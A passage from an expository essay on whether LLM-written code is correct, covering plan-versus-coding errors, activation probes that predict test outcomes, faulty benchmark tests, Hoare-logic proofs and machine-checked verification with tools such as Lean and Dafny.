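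Hadhoud and colleagues also had three open-weight models code from plans written by stronger models such as GPT-5. The three models always did at least as well with these plans as with their own. In some cases they did better than with the expert's plan, which again suggests that the wording of a plan affects the result. Sometimes the weaker model coded a plan more successfully than the stronger model that had written it, so the correctness of the program depends on the model that writes the code as well as on the plan.

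The models that wrote programs in both C++ and Python nearly always did worse in Python. Python is slower, so a program can exceed the time limit even if it uses the right algorithm.

In a small follow-up experiment, four open-weight models could revise their work up to five times. They saw the verdict on their code, such as "wrong answer", but not the tests. Revising the code while the plan stayed fixed improved the pass rate more than revising the plan. This suggests that many of the faults were in the code, although a model could have replaced the plan's method while rewriting the code.

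The 80% figure may also overstate how often the model faithfully codes its plan. The expert graded the plans but did not check whether the accepted programs followed them, so some of the 12 successes could be programs that departed from the plan and happened to be correct.

The larger uncertainty is whether results for written plans apply to plan representations. A written plan stays in the text, so the model can attend to it at every later token. A plan in the hidden states does not stay available in this way, and another plan can override it, as the features for the minus sign did in the tetrahedral-number exercise. Written plans are also more detailed. GPT-5's plan for one of the exam problems specifies the data structure, the formula for the answer and what to do if a position can be zero, while a readout of a few words would include none of this.

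For both reasons, 80% is probably too optimistic for a plan that someone knows only from a readout. But a model's hidden states might contain details that the model would never write down, and these could help it code the plan correctly. Only an experiment that grades plans decoded from activations could settle the question.

### Whether wrong ideas are the larger problem

Several researchers have argued that language models fail mostly because they have the wrong idea, and that they code the right one fairly reliably. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) made an early case for this in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*. They took programs that had passed all the tests, had a model describe each one in words, and gave the descriptions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Even a description of about 10 tokens raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate considerably,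 and longer ones raised it further.

In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The pass rate for each sketch tended towards 0% or 100%. If most failures were random coding slips, more sketches would have produced a mix of passing and failing programs. The researchers concluded that success depends mainly on whether the sketch is correct.

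Their search method, PlanSearch, applies this idea by generating many different plans before it writes any code. With 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one passing program for 77.0% of the problems. Without such plans, the best result for any model they tested was 60.6% with the same number of attempts.

Wang and colleagues did not check whether the sketches were correct. If all 25 programs from a sketch fail, the sketch may be wrong, or it may be right but leave out a detail that the model gets wrong every time. Such failures therefore can't show whether the sketch or the coding was at fault. The experiment also left out problems that the model always or never solved.

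In a later study, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had programming olympiad medallists examine 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans did, and 25 fewer in implementation logic. Only the human submissions had errors in setting initial values, like the one in the faulty maximum subarray program. The model's programs almost never crashed.

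This is good evidence that coding was a relative strength of o3-mini, and Zheng and colleagues report that preliminary checks of other models showed the same pattern. The comparison is limited, though, because human contestants can run their program on the problem's examples before they submit it, and the model could not. The model submitted 45 more programs that failed on those examples than the humans did, and a contestant would have noticed and fixed many of these errors.

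The sample also contains only failures. It can show what caused a failure, but not how often a correct plan leads to one. The 22 graded plans show why this distinction matters. Ten of the programs failed, and seven of those had incorrect plans, so

P(incorrect plan | failure) = 7/10 = 70%.

This agrees with the view that wrong ideas cause most failures. But

P(failure | correct plan) = 3/15 = 20%.

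The 20% figure applies to someone who has read a correct plan from a model's activations, because they already know that the plan is right.

As models get better at planning, wrong plans will cause a smaller share of failures, unless coding improves just as quickly. If 95% of plans were correct and models still miscoded a fifth of those, about four in five failures would come from coding errors.

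The expert's plans also help estimate how many failures come from wrong ideas. With these plans, GPT-5, the strongest model, failed 14 problems instead of 27, a drop of about half. The average failure rate across all 19 models fell by only about a fifth, from 76.8% to 62.3%. The weaker models often could not use a correct plan, either because they misunderstood it or because they could not code it.

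### Studies of errors in 2026

Several studies from 2026 classify the errors in generated code, but none grades the plan separately from the program. One covers models released as recently as the summer of 2025. GPT-5 appeared that August, and stronger models have followed it.

*FrontierOR* (2026) tests 12 models on 180 optimisation problems from the research literature, such as planning delivery routes and scheduling machines. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that ran without an error on a small test case for 99% of the problems, after up to five rounds of debugging. On the large cases, the programs returned a valid solution within the time limit only 69% of the time.

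Implementation errors, such as undefined variables and invalid array positions, were the largest category for Claude Fable 5 (32.0% of its error labels) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.6%). For Claude Opus 4.6, the largest category was constraint errors (39.1%), such as ignoring a vehicle's capacity. The strongest models therefore still make coding errors, at least on hard tasks of this kind.

But these categories describe the program, so they cannot show what the model had planned. If a program ignores a vehicle's capacity, the model may have overlooked the limit when it chose a method, or it may have planned for the limit and left it out of the code. The percentages are also shares of all errors, so, like the counts in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, they do not measure how often a correct plan is miscoded.

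Verdicts from an automatic judge give even less information about the cause of a failure. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a detailed plan and a proof before solving 315 contest problems in Python. Wrong answers made up 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115. Jha and Jha conclude that the main weakness is algorithmic reasoning. But a correct plan can also lead to a "wrong answer" verdict if it is miscoded, for example if the loop in a knapsack program runs in the wrong direction. Jha and Jha could have used the written plans to separate the two causes, but they classified failures only by verdict.

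It also used at most three tests per problem, so it may have accepted some faulty programs, and it limited each response to 2,048 tokens. Claude's compile errors rose from 9 to 31 when it had to write a plan and a proof first. Jha and Jha attribute the increase to faulty formatting, but the token limit may also have cut off some programs.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) covers far more programs, 86,726 in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 failed while running. Even the largest models in the study often made simple mistakes, such as using a variable without declaring it or forgetting an import. These errors are clearly in the code rather than in the method, because no method for solving a problem requires an undeclared variable.

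Nogueira and colleagues leave out programs that return a wrong answer or take too long, because classifying those requires judging what the program was meant to do. This excludes every fault like the one in the knapsack program. Most of the seven models in their study are also older or smaller, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026) comes closest to measuring implementation fidelity. It gives a model a problem and pseudocode for the solution, and GPT-5 scores how closely the program follows the pseudocode and, separately, whether it is correct. Comparing the two scores could distinguish a program that departs from its plan from one that follows the plan and still fails. But GPT-5 sees the results of running the program before scoring it, so it may rate a program as less faithful just because it failed.

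## Predicting correctness directly from activations

Even an accurate readout of the method cannot distinguish a correct program from a miscoded one. But a researcher could instead train a probe with the labels "passed" and "failed", rather than "sort" and "keep the largest", to estimate how likely a program is to pass its tests. This could work despite the proof about method labels, because the hidden states may hold information about faults that the label "sort" leaves out.

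The probe's score can reflect different information depending on when the researcher reads the hidden state. Before the model writes any code, the hidden state can contain only what the model has taken from the prompt and anything it has prepared for its answer. During writing, the hidden state also reflects the code so far. Once the program is complete, the model can process all of it, so the probe draws on the model's processing of existing code.

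### Before any code

Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The readout used the hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers, at the last token of each prompt. The model then wrote a program for each problem, and 178 of the 444 (40.1%) passed their tests.

Di Cicco trained the probe on 80% of the problems and used it to predict the outcome for the rest. The average AUC was 0.881 over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen each time using only the training problems.

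AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of failing programs a user must accept to accept a given share of the passing ones. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing program scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Suppose three passing programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one passing and one failing program, and the passing program scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

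AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A user therefore can't determine from AUC what a score of 0.9 means or how many high-scoring programs are correct.

Di Cicco gives a margin of ±0.008, but this covers only the variation between splits of the same 444 problems. A standard approximation for 178 passes and 266 failures puts the uncertainty from the choice of problems at about ±0.035.

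To remove the influence of prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers from length, subtracted the predictions and trained the probe on what remained. The probe achieved the AUC of 0.842 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.657 for length alone. More flexible models using only length did no better than the simple one, so a weak baseline does not explain the probe's lead.

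### A planned program or an easy problem

The probe may have detected a program the model was preparing to write, or only how hard the problem was. The problems range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco adjusted for length but not for difficulty.

Difficulty alone could explain a high AUC. As a hypothetical example, suppose a third of the problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and the model solves 80%, 30% and 10% of them respectively. The overall pass rate would be 40%, like the real one. A readout that distinguished only the three difficulty levels would have an AUC of about 0.82.

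In either case, a score computed from the hidden state at the end of the prompt estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, not whether a particular program is correct. As with the ten sampled knapsack programs, all programs from one prompt share that hidden state, so they get the same score.

The model's repair attempts are also consistent with the failures coming from difficult problems. After a failure, the model was shown its code and the error output and could retry up to four times. It repaired only 20 of the 266 failed programs, 14 of them on the first retry. If most failures had been slips like a wrong loop bound, it might have repaired more, although a 4-billion-parameter model may be poor at finding even small errors. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some programs short and made them fail. A probe could predict those failures by recognising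 problems that need long answers.

In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) compared how well activations at different token positions predict correctness. Four open models wrote ten programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench and in BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries. Klassert never divided one problem's programs between the training and test data. The table gives the AUC at the first token of the response, when the model has read the prompt but written almost nothing, and at the last token of the code.

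| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token | LiveCodeBench, end of code | BigCodeBench, first token | BigCodeBench, end of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On LiveCodeBench, probes achieve about five sixths of their average gain over chance at the first token. Probing after the program is finished adds little, even though the program's text contains every fault. This suggests that much of what these probes detect is the problem's difficulty, though a plan already complete at the first token would produce the same pattern.

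One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare only problems of equal difficulty. Another would be to train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model solves the problem. If the probe predicted the second model's success as well as the first's, the score would mostly reflect the problem.

### While an agent is working

A coding agent can change a program many times, so a score read from the model's activations partway through a run may refer to the current version or a later one. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* examines both. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. After every edit, they checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether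 it broke a test that had passed before.

The best probes for predicting whether code would pass all tests reached an AUC of 0.83 on Qwen3.6 and 0.73 on Laguna. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50, which is chance level, so the original probes had not simply memorised their data.

But shuffling does not rule out other explanations. The agent starts from a program that fails some of the tests, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting whether the agent has made its main edit yet. The results for compiling suggest a similar shortcut. On SWE-Bench-Pro, which covers several programming languages, a probe on Laguna's first layer reached 0.76, almost as high as the best layer's 0.78. The probe may have detected the language, which would help it predict compiling if programs in some languages failed to compile more often. Probes for compiling performed close to chance when they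 were trained on another benchmark and tested on SWE-Bench-Verified, which contains only Python, or the reverse.

To look ahead, the researchers trained separate probes to predict whether the program would pass a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC changed as follows:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
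| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

At 0.55, the probe ranks a passing case above a failing one 55% of the time, which is of little use for a decision about a single run. The 25-step look-ahead also covers few edits, because most steps consist of reading files, reasoning or running tests. The median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later, or only an edit or two different.

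### After the program is complete

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) studies finished programs. In one example, a function should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. For [5,8,7,1], the answer is 12, because positions 0 and 2 hold 5 and 7. A faulty program starts its loop at position 1 instead of 0 and returns 1. CodeLlama-7B gave the faulty program a higher probability than the correct one, and asking the model how confident it was did not help either. A score computed from the model's hidden states ranked the correct program first.

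To build the score, Ribeiro and colleagues showed a model a correct and an incorrect program for the same task and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They did this for many such pairs and found the direction v along which the differences varied most. The score of a new program with hidden state h is

s = h · v,

which measures how far h extends in that direction. They point out that the score by itself does not classify a program as correct. It only allows a comparison between candidates.

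In the main test, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters picked the correct program out of four in 50% to 56% of cases on BigCodeBench and in 41% to 61% on HumanEval, a set of 164 shorter Python problems. Asking a model for its confidence succeeded in at most 41% of cases.

But in this test, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from other language models. On BigCodeBench, the program to which the model gave the highest probability was correct only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The reference solutions must therefore differ systematically from the model-written programs, and a score could reflect that difference without detecting a fault.

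A second experiment avoids this problem because each model ranked ten of its own programs. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct, compared with a random choice. Each direction came from other tasks in the same benchmark.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, by score | BigCodeBench, random | BigCodeBench, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
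| Qwen | 64.5% | 85.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 63.6% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the score did slightly worse than chance for all four models. Directions from a small set of artificial tasks did better, beating random choice for three of the four. But the source of the pairs could also make results much worse. On HumanEval, Qwen reached a correct program only 28.1% of the time with a direction from a third benchmark, MBPP+. Few of the ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

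The score looks better when a user can check several programs. On HumanEval, Mistral's five highest-scoring programs included a correct one for 64.5% of the tasks, and all ten included one for 67.8%. On BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and colleagues report that their best variant improved on a single attempt by 51.1% on average. Random selection improved on a single attempt by 32.5%, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct program, so the score's own contribution is much smaller than 51.1%.

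### When only one detail is wrong

A correct program and an independent failed attempt can differ in algorithm, variable names and layout as well as in the fault. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* tests whether pairs that differ only in the fault give a better score. The researchers made one small change to each correct program, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, a 5 with a 6, or `if x` with `if not x`. They kept only changes that made the program fail its tests, which left 27,928 faulty versions for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

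These programs resemble the miscoded knapsack solution, which implements a correct method but gets one detail wrong. A direction built from some of the pairs identified the correct program in 83.3% of new pairs from BigCodeBench and 71.6% of those from HumanEval. The hidden states of a model reading finished code therefore contain information about single faults.

The result may overstate how well a direction detects realistic mistakes. Some of the changes delete a whole statement or make a function return `None`, and the researchers did not check whether a programmer or a model would plausibly make them. A direction could separate such pairs by picking up on how odd the changed code looks. That would help less with a loop that runs the wrong way, because loops that run either way are common.

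The direction that detected these faults also did not generalize to other failures. It picked the correct program from four candidates on BigCodeBench only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction built from ordinary failed attempts on the same benchmark reached 56.7%. On HumanEval the difference was smaller, 47.6% against 52.8%.

The researchers did not run the reverse test, which would apply a direction built from ordinary failures to pairs with a single fault. That test would be more relevant to a miscoded solution. Without it, it is unknown whether an ordinary correctness score would detect one wrong detail in a program that follows the right method.

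They did find that the score depends heavily on how one builds it. Across 576 combinations of settings, models and data, only one choice was consistently better. It replaces the direction of greatest variation with the difference between two averages,

v = (average hidden state of correct programs) − (average hidden state of incorrect programs).

On BigCodeBench, the best combination of settings raised the success rate to between 71% and 77%. That combination averaged the hidden states over the whole response, but on HumanEval the last token usually worked better.

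### Finding the faulty line

A score for the whole program does not show where the bug is, so Klassert also tried to predict which lines were faulty. To label these lines, Klassert had a second model repair each failed LiveCodeBench program with as few changes as it could, then marked the changed lines as faulty. In a manual check of 100 cases, the labels matched the bug's actual location in nearly 90%.

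For programs already known to be faulty, the three lines with the highest scores included a marked line 81% of the time in the best setting. The rate expected by chance depends on how many lines are marked. In the known-faulty programs from Qwen3-Coder, 41.6% of lines are marked, so if the marked lines were spread evenly across programs, three lines chosen at random would include one about 80% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 17.1% of lines marked, the figure would be about 43%. A hit rate of 81% would therefore be a large improvement over chance for GPT-OSS-20B, but possibly almost no improvement for Qwen3-Coder.

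Predicting faulty lines was much harder when the data also included correct programs. In a version of the Qwen3-Coder data limited to correct programs and small bugs, only 1.2% of the lines are faulty. At that rate, even if a probe flagged 80% of the faulty lines and only 20% of the sound ones, fewer than 5% of the lines it flagged would be faulty.

### From a score to trust

The same arithmetic applies to whole programs. Suppose a user accepts every program whose score is above some threshold, and this threshold lets through 80% of the correct programs and 20% of the faulty ones. If the scores of correct and faulty programs follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, close to Di Cicco's result. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

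P(correct | accepted) = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)),

where b, the base rate, is the share of all programs that are correct.

| Correct before the score | Correct among accepted programs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

The odds that an accepted program is correct are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the odds for all programs, whatever the base rate. With Di Cicco's base rate of 40.1%, the user would accept about 142 correct programs and 53 faulty ones, so about 73% of accepted programs would be correct.

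A stricter threshold raises the share of accepted programs that are correct, but it also rejects more correct programs. If half of all programs are correct and the user wants 99% of the accepted ones to be correct, the two bell curves imply a threshold that accepts only about 6% of the correct programs. This figure is only a rough guide because it depends on the far ends of the assumed curves.

A high base rate can also make a probe look better than it is. Klassert's best F1 score was 0.96, for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench. F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that are accepted. About 87% of the Nemotron programs in that dataset were correct, so accepting all of them would give an F1 score of about 0.93.

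The calculation is less certain when someone already knows the model's plan is correct. In the small expert-graded sample, 80% of programs with correct plans passed, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives 16 to 1, or 94%. This assumes the score separates miscoded programs from correct ones as well as it separates failing programs in general from correct ones. If the score mainly detects hard problems and wrong ideas, it would accept miscoded programs almost as often as correct ones, and the figure would stay near 80%.

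### What a score can be used for

A score can be useful without being reliable enough to replace checking. Suppose a team has 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct. With the same threshold as before, the score rejects 180 correct programs and 80 faulty ones. Reviewing those 260 programs would cover 80 of the 100 faulty ones, compared with about 26 if the team chose 260 programs at random. But the 740 accepted programs include the other 20 faulty ones, and the score doesn't help find them unless the team lowers its threshold for review.

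A score computed before the model writes any code could help decide which problems to give to a stronger model or a person. It can't rank several programs written from the same prompt, which requires a score computed during or after the writing. Klassert suggests first finding risky programs and then ranking the lines within them.

Some uses need a probability instead of a ranking, such as deciding whether the risk of failure justifies a review. Klassert measured the quality of these probabilities with the Brier skill score, which compares their squared errors with those of a forecast that always gives the base rate. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the base rate scores 0. A probe for Qwen3-Coder scored 0.48 on LiveCodeBench. On a version of BigCodeBench with more detailed prompts, a probe at the first token ranked better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61, but its probabilities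 were less accurate than the base rate, with a skill score of −0.08.

All of these figures come from tasks similar to those used for the training labels, which record only whether a program passed a particular set of tests. Performance often drops when the tasks change. In the robustness experiments, the average success rate at picking one program out of four on BigCodeBench was 52% with directions from the same benchmark, 35% with directions from MBPP+ and 22% with directions from artificial tasks.

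Klassert found a similar drop. The best Qwen3-Coder probe from LiveCodeBench had an AUC of only 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Under the two-bell-curve model, a threshold that treats both kinds of error equally would accept about 61% of the correct programs and 39% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs were correct, 61% of the accepted ones would be correct, instead of the 80% calculated earlier. Individual scores don't reveal this drop, so a user with a new kind of task has to run some of the programs to find out how reliable the scores are for that task.

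## What it takes to guarantee the program

A correctness score estimates how likely a program is to work. To find out whether it does, we have to examine the program itself, by running it or reasoning about its text. A run shows what the program does on one input, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### What a test suite establishes

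If a program C passes its tests on a set of inputs T, then C(u) = S(u) for every u in T. The tests give only indirect evidence about other inputs. A program for the digits task could pass by storing the answers to the three test lists in a table and returning 0 for everything else.

Testing every input would show whether the program is correct, but a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 585 years.

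Passing random tests can show that a program probably fails rarely. If it fails on a fraction ε of the inputs it receives in use, then n independent tests drawn from the same inputs all pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. This falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. So 1,000 passed tests make a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a fault that appears on only one input in a million. The conclusion also depends on the tests resembling real use, and few testers would try an array of a billion elements.

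The first kind of test-suite error is passing a faulty program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds test inputs to existing benchmarks. A language model proposes some of the inputs, and the tool makes others by altering existing ones. The larger test set for HumanEval exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original one. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus multiplied the number of tests by 81, and pass rates fell by 13.6 to 15.3 percent on average.

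The second kind of error is to reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of that benchmark, which has 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed.

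Most of these tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation (35.5% of the audited tasks). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a program that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails on the import. Other tests were too wide and checked behaviour that was not in the description (18.8%). One description covers a single fault in a function for modular roots, but the tests also cover two others.

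The audit looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be faulty. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with the newer SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Correctness probes learn from test verdicts, so faulty tests also give them wrong labels.

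### Proving a program correct

A proof about a program usually takes the form of a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{P} c {Q}.

The triple means that if the precondition P is true when the program c starts, and c finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. P and Q together form the specification.

The following binary search returns the first position in a list whose element is at least x, or the length of the list if there is none:

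```python
def search(a, x):
    low, high = 0, len(a)
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if a[mid] < x:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

P is the condition that `a` is a list of numbers in ascending order. Q is the condition that every element before the returned position is less than x and every element from that position on is at least x.

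The loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs a statement that stays true however often it runs, called a loop invariant. Here the invariant I is that 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ len(a), every element before `low` is less than x, and every element from `high` on is at least x. The rule for loops is that if {I and B} body {I} holds, where B is the loop's condition, then so does

{I} while B: body {I and not B}.

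The proof has four steps.

1. At the start, `low` is 0 and `high` is the length of the list. No elements come before `low` or from `high` on, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and `low < high`. Then low ≤ mid < high, so `a[mid]` exists. If it is less than x, so is everything before it, because the list ascends, and moving `low` to `mid + 1` preserves the invariant. Otherwise `a[mid]` and everything after it are at least x, and moving `high` to `mid` preserves it.
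3. The loop ends when `low < high` is false. Since low ≤ high still holds, the two are equal, and the invariant becomes Q.
4. The distance high − low shrinks to half or less on every pass, so the loop must end. A list of a billion elements takes at most 30 passes.

The fourth step is separate because a Hoare triple in this form only covers programs that finish. If the line `low = mid + 1` were `low = mid`, the invariant would still hold, so the first three steps would succeed. But for the list [1] and x = 2, `low` and `mid` would both stay at 0, and the program would run forever.

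If the last line of the loop were `high = mid - 1`, the second step would fail, because the element at `mid - 1` may be less than x. For [1,3] and x = 3, this version returns 0 instead of 1. All three programs use binary search, and checking the four steps shows which one is correct.

The second step also relies on the midpoint lying between `low` and `high`. That is true in Python, but in Java the sum of two large positions can overflow and make the midpoint negative. Someone who reasons about ordinary whole numbers can therefore prove a Java program correct that crashes. Avoiding this requires one more condition, which says that every intermediate result fits into 32 bits:

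−2^31 ≤ low + high ≤ 2^31 − 1.

The existing precondition does not imply this, so the proof fails here and exposes the fault. Requiring the array to have fewer than 2^30 elements is enough to complete the proof. Computing the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` is also enough, because neither the difference nor the result can then exceed the length of the array.

### Why no general procedure exists

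No tool can take any program and any specification and always report correctly whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless this is true of all programs or of none.

A tool that could always recognise whether a program meets the specification S could also decide whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. For any program A and input a, we can write a new program that first runs A on a, ignores the result, and then runs a program known to meet S. The new program meets S exactly when A stops on a, so checking it against S would also determine whether A stops on a.

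The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, so it does not affect the proof of the binary search above. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, because each step either follows a rule or does not. Finding the proof is the difficult part. A verification tool may need a person or a language model to supply the invariant, and it may stop without an answer even when the program is correct.

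### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Language models can now write both the program and the proof. Three systems for checking them are common in this research. In Lean, the author writes a proof and a small program checks every step. In Dafny, the author adds preconditions, postconditions and invariants to the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

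*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, from which models are asked to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but the sets of problems differ, so the rates are not directly comparable across languages. On the simpler task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

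A failure in these experiments is different from a failed test in use. If the checker rejects a proof, the program may still be correct, but nobody is falsely assured that it is, and the model can try again. *DafnyBench* (2024) makes this point about generated programs in general. Nobody has to verify the model, because it can make several attempts until one passes the check.

These tasks supplied the specification, but *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can write it. For each of 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval, a model has to turn the description into a formal specification and prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The model then has to write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification. The best methods in the original evaluation completed all the steps for only one problem.

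*VERINA* (2025) covers the same steps in Lean, but it first tries to compare the model's specification with the reference using an automatic prover, and uses tests only if that fails. The prover rarely succeeds, so the evaluation of specifications still relies mostly on testing.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on CLEVER. The agents could search Lean's library and revise a proof after each error message. The researchers counted a program as certified when Lean accepted the proof that it met the reference specification.

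| Agent | Certified (of 161) | Certified, sound references only (of 78) | Whole sequence (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 | 55 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 | 56 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 | 35 |

After another run in which it wrote several specifications per problem, Claude had completed the whole sequence for 59 problems. The original evaluation used earlier models and allowed only 600 seconds, so better models explain only part of the increase from one. The problems are single functions like those in HumanEval, and the models may have seen similar solutions in training. Still, for such functions, a current agent can usually supply a proof along with the program.

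Two of the remaining problems were out of reach for a different reason. One concerns the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Nobody has proved that the sequence always reaches 1, so nobody can prove that a program that follows it until it reaches 1 always stops.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its formal specification, which may not match what the user wanted. If a specification for sorting only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same elements as the input.

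Such errors were common in CLEVER, even though people had written its reference specifications carefully. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding. In 15 of the 80, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". For the binary search, this mistake would turn "if position i comes before the result, then a[i] < x" into "position i comes before the result, and a[i] < x". Because the condition must hold for every position, the second version requires all elements to be less than x, so no program can meet it for every list.

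A fault that makes a specification too weak can go unnoticed, whereas one that makes it too strict at least prevents a proof. Of the 104 programs that Claude certified, 34 met a reference specification that the audit had found faulty. Those programs may do what the problem description asks, but their proofs do not establish that they do.

In 13 other problems, the reference was sound but the description could reasonably be read another way, often for inputs at the edge of what it covers. The empty list in the digits task is one example. Someone has to decide what the program should do in such cases before a proof can establish whether it is correct.

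A specification of outputs also does not limit running time. The program that tries every ordering of the digits is provably correct, but a contest judge would still reject it for being too slow. To rule out such programs, the specification has to include a limit on the number of steps, like the 30 passes in the binary search, and the proof has to show that the program stays within that limit.

The proof is also about the program text, but a computer runs machine code. A fault in the compiler or interpreter can make a proven program behave incorrectly. *DafnyBench* describes a way to produce correct low-level code that uses a "(hopefully) verified correct compiler". A proof also may not cover a translation of the program into another language. For example, Lean's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a proof about them does not cover a Java version that uses 32-bit integers.

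A program also depends on the processor that runs it. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. No proof about a program's text would have revealed this error, but running the division did. A program that has been proven correct still needs some testing because tests, though they cover few inputs, check the compiler and the processor along with the program.

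### A guarantee about the model

A proof that one program is correct does not cover the next program the model writes. A guarantee about the model would have to cover its outputs for a range of prompts. Interpretability might help, because an explanation of how a network computes its answers can shorten a proof about those answers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each model read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. It had one layer with a single attention head, no multi-layer perceptron, and hidden states of 32 numbers, for a total of about 8,300 weights. Gemma-2-2B has more than 200,000 times as many.

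The researchers worked out the method from the weights. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. If the input contains 10 and 12, the 12 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 10, so the model mostly copies the 12.

They then looked for a lower bound b on the model's average accuracy:

E[f(correct answer, model's answer)] ≥ b,

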